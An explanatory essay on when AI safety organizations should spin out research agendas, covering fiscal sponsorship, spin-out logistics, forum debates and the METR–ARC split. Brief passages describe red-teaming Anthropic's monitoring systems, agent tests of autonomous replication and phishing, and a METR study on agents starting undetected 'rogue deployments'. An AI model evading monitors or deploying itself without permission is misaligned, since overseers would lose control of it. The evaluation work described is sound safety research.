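# Incubating and spinning out AI safety agendas: when to separate and when to stay together

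## How an agenda is incubated and how it becomes a separate organization

AI safety research tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including harm from AI systems escaping human control. Small non-profit organizations do much of this work, and they tend to divide it by agenda. An agenda is a line of research with its own problem, methods and account of how success would reduce risk from AI. A multi-agenda organization runs two or more agendas under one leadership, board and budget. Occasionally, such an organization spins out one of its agendas as a separate organization.

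The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, works on mathematical alignment theory. Its researchers look for formal explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does, hoping to predict when it will stop behaving well. They reject an algorithm if they can describe a plausible way it would eventually fail. This lets them discard most candidates without building them, but they may overlook methods that would work on real models. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director gives the project roughly a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' own labour obsolete.

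METR, which was part of ARC until December 2023, is an evaluator, an organization that tests AI models or developers' safety claims, often with access that the developer grants. It tests frontier models, the most advanced ones, to measure what AI agents can do on a computer and whether anyone would notice an agent doing something no human intended. In one project, METR lent Anthropic a staff member for three weeks to attack the company's internal monitoring systems and find the holes. Such work depends on engineers, computing power and the trust of companies with secrets to protect, and tests that precede a model's release have to fit the developer's schedule. Theoretical work at ARC depends much less on these things.

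One organization may hold such different agendas because it is uncertain which of them will work. In a late 2023 post, *What's New at FAR.AI*, the research non-profit FAR.AI said it explored a range of directions and expanded the most promising, whereas other laboratories bet on one. It looked for agendas too large for a lone academic and of no interest to a for-profit company. Another reason is to share overheads, since two organizations half the size would each need someone to do the payroll. FAR.AI then had 11.5 full-time equivalents (one equals one person working full time), and three people handled operations for the research, a shared office and a series of workshops.

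### Incubation and the choices open to a host

Incubation means running a new project inside an existing organization, called the host, or with the host's support, until the project can stand alone or the host absorbs or closes it.

Some hosts have searched for projects to incubate. The think tank Rethink Priorities ran one such programme, and its *Existential Security Incubation* described the procedure as of 2024. Researchers listed hundreds of ideas and ranked them by likely impact, cost, possible harm, how neglected they were by others and how easily someone could run a pilot. They then recruited founders and helped them with seed money, mentoring and administration. Condor Camp, a talent programme in Brazil, began as one researcher's project at Rethink Priorities. After a pilot and a year of experiments, a new director took over, but the programme remained legally part of Rethink Priorities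 rather than becoming a separate organization.

A host with a growing agenda on its hands has roughly six choices.

| Choice | Who has the final say | Who employs the staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the agenda as an ordinary team | The host's leadership and board | The host |
| Give it its own name and leader | The host's board | The host |
| Sponsor it fiscally | The sponsor's board, within the terms of an agreement | Usually the sponsor |
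| Spin it out | The new organization's board | The new organization |
| Hand it to another body | The receiving body's board | The receiving body |
| Close it | The host's board, which also disposes of leftover money | Nobody |

A project can pass through several of these in turn. The last two get little attention, but both impose duties on the charity. According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship*, a charity that transfers a project should first check that the recipient has valid tax status and purposes that cover the work. If the project is closing, the charity should grant any remaining assets to another organization that will use them for the same purposes.

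### Fiscal sponsorship, step by step

A 501(c)(3) is a US charity, named after the section of the tax code that exempts it from income tax. Under *Exemption requirements*, from the IRS, the US tax authority, the organization must exist exclusively for charitable or similar purposes, and none of its earnings may go to private owners. It may not campaign for candidates or make lobbying a substantial part of its activity. Donors can deduct their gifts, and many private foundations give only to organizations with this status.

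Under fiscal sponsorship, an existing charity receives the money and takes legal responsibility for a new project that has no charitable status of its own. In the comprehensive version, which lawyers call Model A, the project is legally part of the sponsor. In Model C, the project is a separate entity that runs its own affairs and receives grants from the sponsor. Model A matters more here because it is the form that *How to accelerate your new EA organization* describes. A member of Rethink Priorities' sponsorship team wrote this guide for founders in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement from which several AI safety groups grew.

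In 2025 the evaluator Apollo Research was still a sponsored project of Rethink Priorities. A donor who wanted to support Apollo paid Rethink Priorities and sent an email earmarking the money for Apollo. The payment route depended on the donor's country. A British donor, for example, gave through the charity Giving What We Can and could claim tax relief. Rethink Priorities promised to assign the whole gift to Apollo.

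Legally, a gift of this kind belongs to the sponsor, which must treat it as a restricted fund for the project's purpose. The sponsor may let the project's leaders manage the fund, but it cannot merely pass the money through. It must keep the final decision on how to spend it, as the non-profit lawyer Takagi (2016) explains in *Fiscal Sponsorship*. If it supervises too little and the project spends charitable money on something else, the sponsor can lose its tax exemption, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025). Much of the caution that project leaders complain about comes from this risk. A lawsuit over one project can also damage all the sponsor's other projects, so sponsors set rules on spending, hiring and travel.

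Under Model A, the researchers are the sponsor's employees. The sponsor runs the payroll, files the tax returns and applies for work visas. It also owns the project's data and intellectual property, which Astera Institute's *Explore fiscal sponsorship* points out to founders before they sign. The think tank Rethink Priorities was one such sponsor. Impala's profile, *Rethink Priorities*, counts 12 supported projects, 71 staff hired for them and 20 visa applications since the sponsorship service began in July 2022.

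The sponsor charges a share of the project's income. The Rethink Priorities staff member says 6–10% is common, while Northeastern University School of Law gives 10–15% for comprehensive sponsorship and Astera Institute gives 10–20%. At these rates, a team that raises $1 million a year would pay between $60,000 and $200,000, which may still be less than the cost of hiring people to do the same work.

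Either the sponsor or the project can end the arrangement. The sponsor can wind down its support, or its board can instead change the direction of a project it has come to dislike. The project usually has a small steering committee, whose main power is the right to terminate the agreement and have the project moved to another qualified charity. Takagi regards this right as the one general legal difference between a Model A project and any internal programme.

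### The steps of a spin-out

A spin-out transfers a team and its agenda from a host to a new, legally separate organization. For example, 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that has recently concentrated on AI-related work, was part of Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities that housed several projects. After considering leaving at various points in previous years, it began to examine the question again in May 2023, published its decision to leave that December, and completed the separation in May 2025, some 17 months later. Giving What We Can, another project of the same host, took about nine months, from a December announcement to the end of the following August.

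A new organization first needs a leader and its own board, because it can no longer rely on its host's board. It may discover other gaps at the same time. 80,000 Hours' *Announcing our plan to become an independent organisation* lists a chief executive, a board and internal systems staff among the things the charity still had to find. A spin-out can stall at this point if it begins before anyone has agreed to lead it.

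Legal status is often the slowest step. A new US charity incorporates, then applies to the IRS for recognition. As of March 2026, the IRS was issuing 80% of its decisions on the full application within 191 days and had not yet assigned applications from after 8 September 2025 to a reviewer. A shorter form for small organizations takes weeks, but a research team with several salaries to pay will probably be too big to use it. Until the IRS recognizes the new charity, it normally runs no programmes and raises no money, so the project stays inside its sponsor. Astera Institute advises planning three to six months ahead, which looks tight given the IRS queue unless the team already has a charity set up.

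During the wait, Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit* advises against giving the new organization exactly the same name as the project still inside the sponsor. Donors would not know which of the two was asking for money, and a state regulator might treat the confusion as misrepresentation or even a sign of fraud.

Some teams instead become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that its directors must weigh against shareholders' returns. A PBC needs no tax exemption and can sell shares to investors, which a charity cannot do. Apollo Research (2026) left its sponsor by becoming a PBC.

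The staff move next. The host is their legal employer, so instead of being reassigned, they usually resign effective on an agreed date and start under new contracts the next day. *Transfers in and out*, a guide to changing sponsors, points out that there may be no promise that the new organization will hire everyone. One of the two organizations also has to pay for accrued leave. The move is more delicate for a researcher whose visa depends on the host, because the new employer must be able to take over the sponsorship before the old job ends.

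Transferring contracts and data needs the consent of outsiders. A landlord or software supplier may have the right to refuse a transfer, and some will insist on a new agreement. Personal data falls under privacy laws that vary between states and countries. Confidential information may have to stay where it is until the party that supplied it agrees to the move. This is a nuisance for a theory group, but it could be the most serious step for an evaluator, because its work depends on agreements with AI developers about access and secrecy, and a developer that has to sign again can ask for new terms.

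Money and intellectual property usually transfer last. The sponsor pays out the project's balance as an exit grant, often after the team has left and the accounts are closed. The grant can be held up if the sponsor will grant only to another 501(c)(3), or if the transfer conflicts with what the original donors intended. The sponsor may also keep some cash for a few months to cover unexpected bills. The two sides often negotiate over old liabilities, because a lawsuit can surface long after the move. Nonprofit Law Blog suggests a compromise in which the successor accepts them only up to the value of the assets it received. In rare cases the sponsor can refuse to recognize the proposed successor, because the sponsor alone is responsible for where the charitable assets go. Intellectual property may need an outside valuation, particularly if the buyer is a company. A charity may not enrich private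 owners, so a PBC has to pay a fair price for what its staff produced while working for the charity.

Even then, some ties remain. When 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it was independent, it had two new British entities, a non-profit company to run the services and a charity to receive donations and own the intellectual property. A former board member of Effective Ventures sat on both boards, and Effective Ventures' general counsel was a trustee of the charity. Such appointments make sense because these people know the organization and its history, but they also mean that the people supervising a new organization may be much the same as before.

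### A separate name, a separate entity and independence

A project can have its own name and policies without being a legally separate organization. As of April 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) had its own name and its own rule against money from for-profit organizations, but it was also a sponsored project accountable to Rethink Priorities' board, which could overrule its researchers. An outsider who read its papers would have had no reason to suspect this.

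A project can also be a separate legal entity and still belong to its sponsor. *The Models*, a summary of the standard handbook on fiscal sponsorship, includes a form in which the project becomes a limited liability company with the sponsor as its sole owner. The company can accept tax-deductible gifts in its own name and shields the sponsor from the project's debts.

An agenda is independent to the extent that its leaders can choose their questions, publish their results and hire whom they like against the wishes of the former host, the main funder or the companies they study. Incorporating reduces the former host's control, but not that of a single large donor or of a developer that can withdraw access to its models. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies but still depends on them for model access and free computing. A host that can overrule a team can also catch its mistakes,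 so a team that leaves loses part of its organizational oversight (the supervision that a board, funders and peers provide) and has to build a replacement.

The question is therefore for which agendas, and at what stage, a spin-out brings enough focus and independence to justify the months of administration, duplicated staff and weaker supervision that may come with it. Most of the relevant AI safety cases are known only from participants' accounts.

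## The arguments for separating an agenda and for keeping it

Founders, researchers and funders have argued about separation mostly in posts and comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Most had a stake in the answer, and few had evidence beyond their own experience. They also tended to ask whether the field needs more organizations, which is slightly different from asking whether a host should spin out an agenda. A spin-out takes people away from existing teams, unlike a new organization that hires from outside AI safety.

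### Slow growth and the case for more organizations

Marius Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (September 2023) makes the fullest case for new organizations. Hobbhahn had recently founded Apollo Research, and he called the post "certainly biased" for that reason. He argued that many people who could do useful safety research cannot find a job doing it, and that existing organizations grow too slowly to hire them. He also argued that most of these people would otherwise contribute nothing to AI safety, so little is lost if a new organization fails. He concluded that funders should back new organizations even if more than half of them fail.

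For the first premise, he guessed that there were between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as posts. The low figure is for people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the high figure is for those who could within half a year, given decent mentoring. He admitted he had no solid method. He based the guess on Apollo's hiring round and on seeing whom other employers and training programmes turned down.

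The second premise rests on a target for growth. Hobbhahn estimated that 100 to 500 people worked full time on alignment and compared the task with the Manhattan Project (130,000 people) and the Apollo programme (400,000), which implies roughly thousandfold growth. He thought a handful of existing organizations could manage tenfold growth every four years, or 78% a year. He wanted tenfold growth every two years, or 216% a year, because he expected transformative AI by 2033 or sooner, and he doubted that existing organizations could grow that fast. He labelled this part speculative, and the comparison is loose, since most of the Manhattan Project's workers built or ran plants.

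Hobbhahn advised people in existing organizations to stay in nearly all circumstances. The part of his case that applies to a spin-out is the exception he made for a researcher whose agenda could employ many more people but whose organization could not put that researcher in a position to develop it.

Ben West, a commenter, thought that most people able to found an organization could also be senior managers in an existing one, and would probably achieve more there. Hobbhahn answered that existing organizations were not hiring fast enough for them to build a team as quickly there, and might have no place for an unusual agenda. West doubted the point about hiring. He replied that organizations usually grow in proportion to their size, so 10% growth adds ten posts to a staff of 100 but only one to a staff of ten, and asked why AI safety should be different.

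Magdalena Wache offered a possible answer in another comment on the post. She had once thought it better to enlarge existing organizations, because they already had managers and operations staff and because more colleagues meant more collaboration. Then she noticed that these organizations weren't just hiring more people, and asked a few of their staff about it. She came to think that growth was much harder than it looked. A larger organization is harder to manage and slower to change direction, its overheads may not shrink much, and its projects share a reputation. That she changed her mind counts for something, but she based her new view on a few conversations.

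Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, gave a simpler explanation. He wrote that FAR.AI would hire only one research engineer in the following months because it could not afford more, though he later became less sure that money was the main constraint. If it was, new organizations would have competed for the same funds.

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy (she has since moved to METR), replied on behalf of Open Philanthropy, one of the main funders. She welcomed the idea of some new organizations but warned that founders inspired by Hobbhahn's post might not find it easy to get a grant. She was the only person there whose main job was to fund technical safety research, and her team lacked the staff to assess all the plausible proposals. In her experience, seed money for a new organization often led to complications, especially with young founders, so she set a higher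 bar for it than for funding the same person's training or doctorate, though she said she was very uncertain about this policy. A team that already has several years of results when it leaves its host presumably looks less risky to a funder than the groups she had in mind.

More funding has since become available. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building will rise from $168 million in 2024 to over $1 billion in 2026. It now looks for founders, partly through a public call named *Project Tailwind*, and has approved $160 million for a new alignment organization called Resolution. It has also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an established laboratory, and a grant to Epoch AI, a research group that is roughly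 tripling its capacity. Existing organizations can evidently plan to grow fast when a funder pays for it, which weakens the argument from slow growth. The shortage of grantmakers that Cotra described persists.

There may still be fewer research jobs than candidates. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd (2025) reported that applications to MATS, a training programme he helps run, were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. Kidd, himself a founder, declared a conflict of interest. One critic replied that people who only want the field to grow can join a large employer such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but added that the results might be bad.

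Another objection is that new groups tend to copy existing agendas. Founders who have to show a funder a plan within months will probably choose a problem that others have already made respectable, so the field gets more organizations but not more ideas. Hobbhahn saw less harm in this and suggested that a new group could spend a year replicating or extending other people's work before developing its own agenda. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, commenting on Kidd's post, thought that most attempts to found organizations in his own area seemed doomed, because founders must constantly judge what is worth doing without a mentor and often without clear feedback. This objection largely doesn't apply to a spin-out whose agenda has already produced results inside the host.

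Slow growth is therefore a good reason for a spin-out only when something other than money holds the agenda back, such as a director who will not let the team expand.

### Other reasons to separate

One such obstacle is leaders' limited attention. Two unrelated agendas raise different questions about whom to hire, what to publish and when to give up. The agenda that interests the director less will wait longer for decisions and get worse ones, so it would do better under somebody with nothing else to run. The best reply is that the host can appoint that person without creating a new organization. Incorporation also takes attention, because the new director has to recruit a board, raise money and deal with auditors. Separation saves time only if the team was spending a lot of time waiting for the host, which it can check before it leaves. Researchers have looked for a similar gain in focus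 from company spin-offs, but a business division is quite different from a team of ten researchers.

The agendas may also need different skills and operations, as theorists and evaluators do. If one set of rules covers both groups, either the theorists follow security procedures they don't need or the evaluators work under ones that are too lax. On this view, each group needs an organization built around its own work. A defender of the host would answer that it can write two sets of rules. A small host may be unable to afford two sets of specialists, but splitting into two small organizations would not make them cheaper.

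Legal separation is more useful when one agenda's findings could hurt another agenda's partners. If one team depends on a donor or AI company that another team's research might embarrass, a leader responsible for both teams has a reason to soften or delay the research, even if nobody asks for it. A former researcher at Rethink Priorities described something like this in the comments on *More centralisation*, a forum post that argued for fewer and larger organizations in effective altruism. The researcher recalled that it was harder to say publicly that work on wild animal welfare was unpromising, because Rethink Priorities received funding for such work and had partners in it, and that each claim went through more scrutiny as the organization grew and had more to lose. This is one person's recollection about animal welfare research, but an AI evaluator whose host organization seeks favours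 from the company being tested would face the same pressure.

A host can respond with a written rule that lets researchers publish without its approval. However, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the host follows it, so a separate board may be worth having even if nobody ever interferes. A spin-out removes only the conflict between the two teams, though, and leaves an evaluator as dependent on developers as before.

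People disagree about whether independence brings any influence. *Hot take*, a polemical forum post, claimed that safety researchers who leave large AI companies lose the computing power and standing they need to matter. A Google DeepMind employee replied that METR had influenced them. Another commenter thought the head of a body overseeing the companies could have more influence than one of many employees inside them. A single testimonial is weak evidence, and these companies are much larger than any charity that might host an agenda.

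Agendas under one name also share a reputation and, usually, legal liability. A scandal, a lawsuit or a bad paper from one team can drive away the other's donors, so leaders become cautious about both. This is an argument for separating when one agenda is much riskier than the other. A leader of Rethink Priorities who commented on *More centralisation* considered pooled legal risk the biggest drawback of large organizations, even though he ran one and thought funders undervalued them. The argument for staying together is that a good reputation is shared too. An unknown team can hire better people, or get a meeting with a minister, because of its host's name. A host that fears lawsuits can also move the risky project into a wholly owned company and keep control of it.

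Finally, donors and the organizations they support both learn less from a gift when the organization runs several agendas. Suppose two organizations run two projects each. Another commenter worked out that 20 of the 24 possible rankings of the four projects are consistent with a gift to the first organization, because the donor need only prefer one of its projects to one of the other organization's. If each ran a single project, the gift would show which one the donor preferred. Donors can earmark their gifts, but the host may then move its unrestricted money to the other project, which cancels the earmark's effect.

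### Reasons to keep the agendas together

The most concrete reason to stay together is that the same budget buys more research. After a split, the two organizations pay twice for overheads such as payroll and legal advice, and one team can no longer use idle processors in the other's computing cluster. *More centralisation* adds that a new project can spend much of its first year on operations and on raising money for its second.

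An organizer of AI safety projects replied on the same post that people can share administration without sharing a boss. The organizer wanted fewer legal entities serving more projects, but not fewer bosses directing more people. Fiscal sponsorship and shared offices work roughly like this. Fiscal sponsorship handles payroll well but protects independence less well, because a sponsor under Model A keeps the final say over spending. Sharing a cluster would be harder for an evaluator that keeps a developer's secrets on its machines.

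Another argument for keeping an agenda in-house is that researchers with different approaches notice each other's mistakes and borrow each other's methods, and do so more readily if they talk every day. On this view, separating them slows both agendas. Some people go further and argue that ten top researchers achieve far more in one organization than split evenly among five, even if the ten live in different cities.

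However, communication takes more effort as a group grows. Ten people form 45 pairs, each of which may need to keep in touch, whereas five teams of two contain only five pairs. Alignment researchers with their own agendas may also have little to offer one another, because each follows a different intuition about where a solution lies. Those who want to collaborate can still do so across organizations. Having rival groups also makes criticism easier, because outsiders can criticize one without fearing that they will end the only work on the problem. Nobody in these exchanges measured how much researchers on different agendas help each other. A host could find out by looking at who has written papers with whom.

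Research agendas often fail. When one does, an organization with several agendas can move its staff to something more promising, and they keep their salaries and visas and lose perhaps a few weeks. An organization with a single agenda has to close, find a new purpose or carry on with work it no longer believes in. If failure is likely, the option to reallocate staff is valuable, and a spin-out gives it up. Hobbhahn answered that the staff of a failed organization can take the skills they have gained to another. Similarly, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the announcement of a fund for early projects, predicts that most of the fund's grants will yield little and that a few great successes will make up for the rest.

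Large organizations do not always use the option. The Rethink Priorities leader guessed that many keep ineffective projects going because of inertia or internal politics, and thought small organizations might close such projects more easily. The option is also less useful when the agendas differ greatly, because few mathematicians can take over an engineer's job at short notice.

A split requires a second leader, and few people can both judge research and run an organization. Either a weaker candidate fills the position or a strong researcher gives up research to take it. Hobbhahn proposed practice as the remedy. He knew many people who had never led research but who, in his judgement, could run an agenda for three to ten people and would learn from their mistakes. Others, including Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues (2026) in *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*, treat the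 shortage of organizations as a problem that practical help for founders can ease. In a particular spin-out, the question is usually just whether the team already has a leader who has been running it.

A departing team also loses an experienced board. Its members have handled budgets, complaints and conflicts of interest before, while a new board has to learn all this when the organization is at its most fragile. One critic of Hobbhahn's post made an argument against separating that is specific to AI safety. The critic argued that every additional independent organization is another place from which dangerous findings could leak, and another group that could act rashly on its own judgement. The critic wanted new teams to be sub-organizations, fully subordinate to the leaders of a main organization and with limited access to hazardous information.

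Keeping several agendas under one board would reduce the number of places where something can go wrong, but a mistake at the top would do more damage, because a poor board would supervise every agenda badly. A board chosen to oversee theorists may also be unable to tell whether an evaluator is doing its job. A team that leaves loses more supervision if the old board was watching it closely.

### What a split costs: an invented example

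Duplicating operations on a fixed budget leaves fewer posts for research. For example, a hypothetical organization with 20 researchers and four operations staff splits into two equal halves, each of which needs three operations staff. If the budget still pays for 24 posts, six now go to operations and 18 to research. For the two halves to produce as much research as before, each researcher must produce just over 11% more.

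If an organization with *N* posts, *s* of them in operations, splits into two halves that each need *k* operations staff, output per researcher must rise by a factor of (*N* − *s*)/(*N* − 2*k*) to keep total output the same. This factor depends heavily on *k* and *N*.

| Invented organization | Operations staff in each half | Researchers before | Researchers after | Rise needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
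| 24 posts, 4 in operations | 2 | 20 | 20 | None |
| 24 posts, 4 in operations | 3 | 20 | 18 | 11% |
| 24 posts, 4 in operations | 4 | 20 | 16 | 25% |
| 12 posts, 2 in operations | 2 | 10 | 8 | 25% |
| 72 posts, 12 in operations | 7 | 60 | 58 | 3% |

A large organization loses little by splitting, while one with a dozen people would need a remarkable improvement in focus to make up for the loss. The 11% figure also holds only if both halves benefit equally. If the researchers who stay work as they did before, the nine who leave must each produce 22% more. If every researcher loses a month to the move, the 11% becomes 21% over the first year and 14% over the first three years.

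This calculation omits the option to reallocate staff. Suppose that each agenda has a one in four chance of failing after a year. If both agendas stay in the host, researchers on a failed one move to the other immediately. After a split, the nine people on a failed agenda each spend six months finding new work, a loss of 4.5 researcher-years. The expected loss across the two agendas is 2.25 researcher-years, which raises the increase needed over two years from 11% to about 19%.

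Credibility favors separation. Suppose one half is an evaluator, and companies and governments discount its findings by 20% while it belongs to the host because they suspect the host's other interests. Its ten researchers then have the effect of eight, and the undivided organization has the effect of 18. The two halves have the same effect after the split if outsiders trust both fully, so separation breaks even without any researcher becoming more productive. If donors who avoided the host also pay for two more posts, the halves can employ 20 researchers again.

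None of these figures comes from a real organization, and nobody can measure research output to within 10%. The calculation is useful mainly for showing a team which numbers to estimate before it decides.

### Four predictions

The arguments lead to four predictions that real cases can support or contradict. Hosts choose which teams to release and probably pick those already doing well, so success after a spin-out is weak evidence that separation helped, unless something visibly connects the two.

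1. Separation should help when the agendas need different operations. The new organization should hire specialists or adopt procedures that its host lacked, and the two should not end up with near-identical administrative staff.

2. It should also help when one agenda requires credibility with outsiders. Companies or governments should grant the new organization access or official tasks that they would have refused its host. A bigger budget would prove little, given how much funding has grown across the field.

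3. Separation should hurt when the agendas share key people. The agenda that loses its best researcher or manager should slow down, unless that person goes on working for both, in which case the split has changed less than the paperwork suggests.

4. It should hurt when the new board or funding base is thin. An organization whose directors are mostly the founder's friends should be slower to notice its mistakes, and one that gets most of its income from a single donor should drift towards whatever that donor wants to fund.

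## ARC Evals and METR: a split between theory and testing

METR's separation from the Alignment Research Center is probably the best-known case in AI safety of an organization spinning out one of its two very different agendas. The two organizations have worked separately for three years. Nearly all public information about the split comes from them and the people who ran them.

### Two agendas in one organization

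Paul Christiano founded ARC after leading alignment research at OpenAI, and he directed its theoretical work. In 2022 Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, started ARC Evals, a project at ARC to test whether the newest models could do dangerous things. It first looked at autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to keep running on a server, get money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself.

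The tests took a lot of practical work. The team connected a language model to a program that carried out its commands, gave it a goal and checked risky steps before they took effect. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested four such agents on 12 tasks, from searching files for a password to stealing a student's login by email. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. For the phishing task, the rules called for staff to intercept any email and reply as the student, who had agreed to be the target. One agent ran on a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet released to the public, and such access requires confidentiality. ARC Evals had two partners that gave it this kind of access, OpenAI and Anthropic.

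Testing also required different skills from theory, few of which would help anyone prove things about neural networks. In Filan's interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes said that much of the job is organizing people and checking that a test isn't broken in some silly way, and that most researchers don't want to do it. In one trial, a research engineer from Anthropic got no score after spending the whole time on an ambitious idea that didn't work. After a result like that, the team has to find out whether the test measures ability or luck.

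The testing team also seems to have grown larger than the theory team. ARC Evals' 2023 report has 12 authors besides Christiano. LessWrong's entry *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, apparently written before he left for a government job, lists three researchers, including him, and one person in operations. ARC Evals used contractors as well as employees, so the author list may overstate the team's size.

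### What was left to separate

The two teams were already working apart. On its early website, ARC Evals described itself as housed at ARC but "largely siloed from ARC's other work". Barnes ran it, with advice from Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. It had its own name and partners, and donors could support it directly. Giving What We Can's *ARC Evals* reports that Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, recommended a $220,000 grant to it from a public fund in 2023.

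ARC still had the final say over Barnes's project, legal responsibility for it and part of the credit. Christiano was ARC's chief executive, so Barnes answered to him and to the board. The team described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude in a March 2023 post titled *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts*, and a mistake in those tests would have embarrassed the theorists too. Any confidentiality agreement with a developer would presumably have bound ARC as a whole.

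The case is therefore a better test of independence than of focus. The two teams hardly worked together, so separating could not reduce their collaboration much, and only Christiano and whoever handled the administration could gain much focus.

ARC Evals separated from ARC 11 weeks after announcing its plan to leave, compared with 17 months for 80,000 Hours. According to METR's *Updates*, it announced the plan on 19 September 2023 and took its new name on 4 December, describing the step as the end of its incubation at ARC. A team that already has a leader, donors and partners has less to build, although preparations may have begun well before the announcement.

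METR also had a second leader ready. Emma Abele joined as chief of staff in March 2023, while the project was still at ARC, and helped set up the new organization. In April 2024 she moved from president to executive director, and Barnes became head of research. Advocates of separation hope for this arrangement, in which a manager trained inside the host frees the founder to do research. It lasted about ten months, until Abele went on leave in February 2025, as METR's *Emma Abele* notes. She remains an adviser and board member. Barnes is now chief executive, and Chris Painter is president. An organization of METR's size needs more than one person who can run it, and that was already hard to arrange in its second year.

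### METR's growth and the time-horizon study

METR's website now names 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy teams. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised about $71 million in commitments. In July 2023, Giving What We Can thought ARC Evals could use "millions of dollars" over the next 18 months. Much of the increase probably reflects the general rise in funding for AI safety.

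METR's best-known result since the split is a way to measure how difficult a task AI agents can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people anywhere from a second to about 30 hours. To find out how long the tasks take, they drew on more than 800 attempts by skilled people, 2,529 hours of work in all. They then gave the tasks to 13 models released since 2019. For each model they fitted a curve that relates its chance of success, *p*, to the time *t* that a person needs for the task. One way to write the curve is

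*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. It describes the difficulty of a task and not how long an agent can keep running.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models at the time, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. Models reached 80% reliability only on tasks about a fifth as long as their 50% horizon. Because the curve is symmetrical, a model should succeed about 20% of the time on tasks five times as long as its 50% horizon, which is just over four hours for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

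The figures depend on who is timed and which tasks are used. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own software on a few tasks from that software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with a larger set of tasks and found faster recent growth.

| | Original tasks | Enlarged set, January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
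| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days means growing about 3.6-fold a year, while 89 days means about 17-fold. The agreement over the whole period is partly due to METR reusing its old estimates for the earliest models. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

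In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the effect on recent models at up to 20%, or only four to six weeks of progress at recent doubling times. A bigger problem is that the tasks are nearly too easy for the models. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR needs longer tasks, which are expensive because someone has to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes.

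The study shows that the testing agenda had come to require engineers, paid contractors and a steady budget, but not that it required a separate organization. Ten of the 12 testers who wrote the 2023 report with Christiano also co-wrote the 2025 paper, which had 25 authors, so METR had kept most of its original team and added to it. Anyone could use most of the models tested, so the study did not depend on developers trusting METR more than they had trusted ARC. With the same money, the same people could probably have done the study inside ARC.

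But such a large project would have been awkward for a small theoretical group to host. METR has had to build operations to match its work, including systems to protect developers' secrets. In 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. ARC had only one operations lead that year. The two organizations did not end up with duplicate administrations, which is consistent with their agendas needing different ones.

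### METR's own agendas

METR has since taken on several agendas of its own. In 2024 Barnes described its work as designing tests, working out how AI might cause a catastrophe and advising on policy. By 2026 it had added research on agents' behaviour and companies' monitoring, as well as surveys and economic studies of how much AI speeds up research. In one randomized trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools, even though they thought the tools had made them faster.

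These agendas depend on one another much more than theory and testing did. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the risk that agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without anyone's knowledge or permission. To judge this risk, METR had to combine three lines of research, on whether agents had the ability, whether they might have a motive and whether the company would notice. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

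Three organizations would each have needed to negotiate access with the same companies and then share confidential findings with one another. METR's experience fits the idea that a host should spin out an agenda that needs different staff and partners, and keep those that rely on the same ones. It does not support the broader rule of one agenda per organization.

### ARC after the split

If the testing project had been distracting ARC from theory, the theorists should have done better after the split. The evidence on whether they did is thin and rather mixed.

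In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, his job was to design and conduct tests of frontier models. ARC's founder had therefore left for a testing job within months of ARC spinning out its own testing team. A spin-out can free a leader from managing a second agenda, but the leader may still leave the first.

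ARC nevertheless seems to have continued to do well. On its research page, a researcher who first interned at ARC in 2022 writes that conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen. Much of ARC's recent work is on estimating what a neural network does by analysing its structure instead of running it. The obvious way to estimate a network's average output over random inputs is to run it many times, but halving the error takes about four times as many runs. ARC is looking for methods that are at least as accurate for the same amount of computing. It has found such methods for some problems and has opened a public contest to improve its algorithms for simple random networks.

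This burst of progress may have little to do with the split. It came more than a year later, and a good idea could have produced it in an organization with two agendas. The judgement also comes from only one insider. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, has written a series of posts on obstacles facing the agenda, so people who know the work well disagree about how promising it is.

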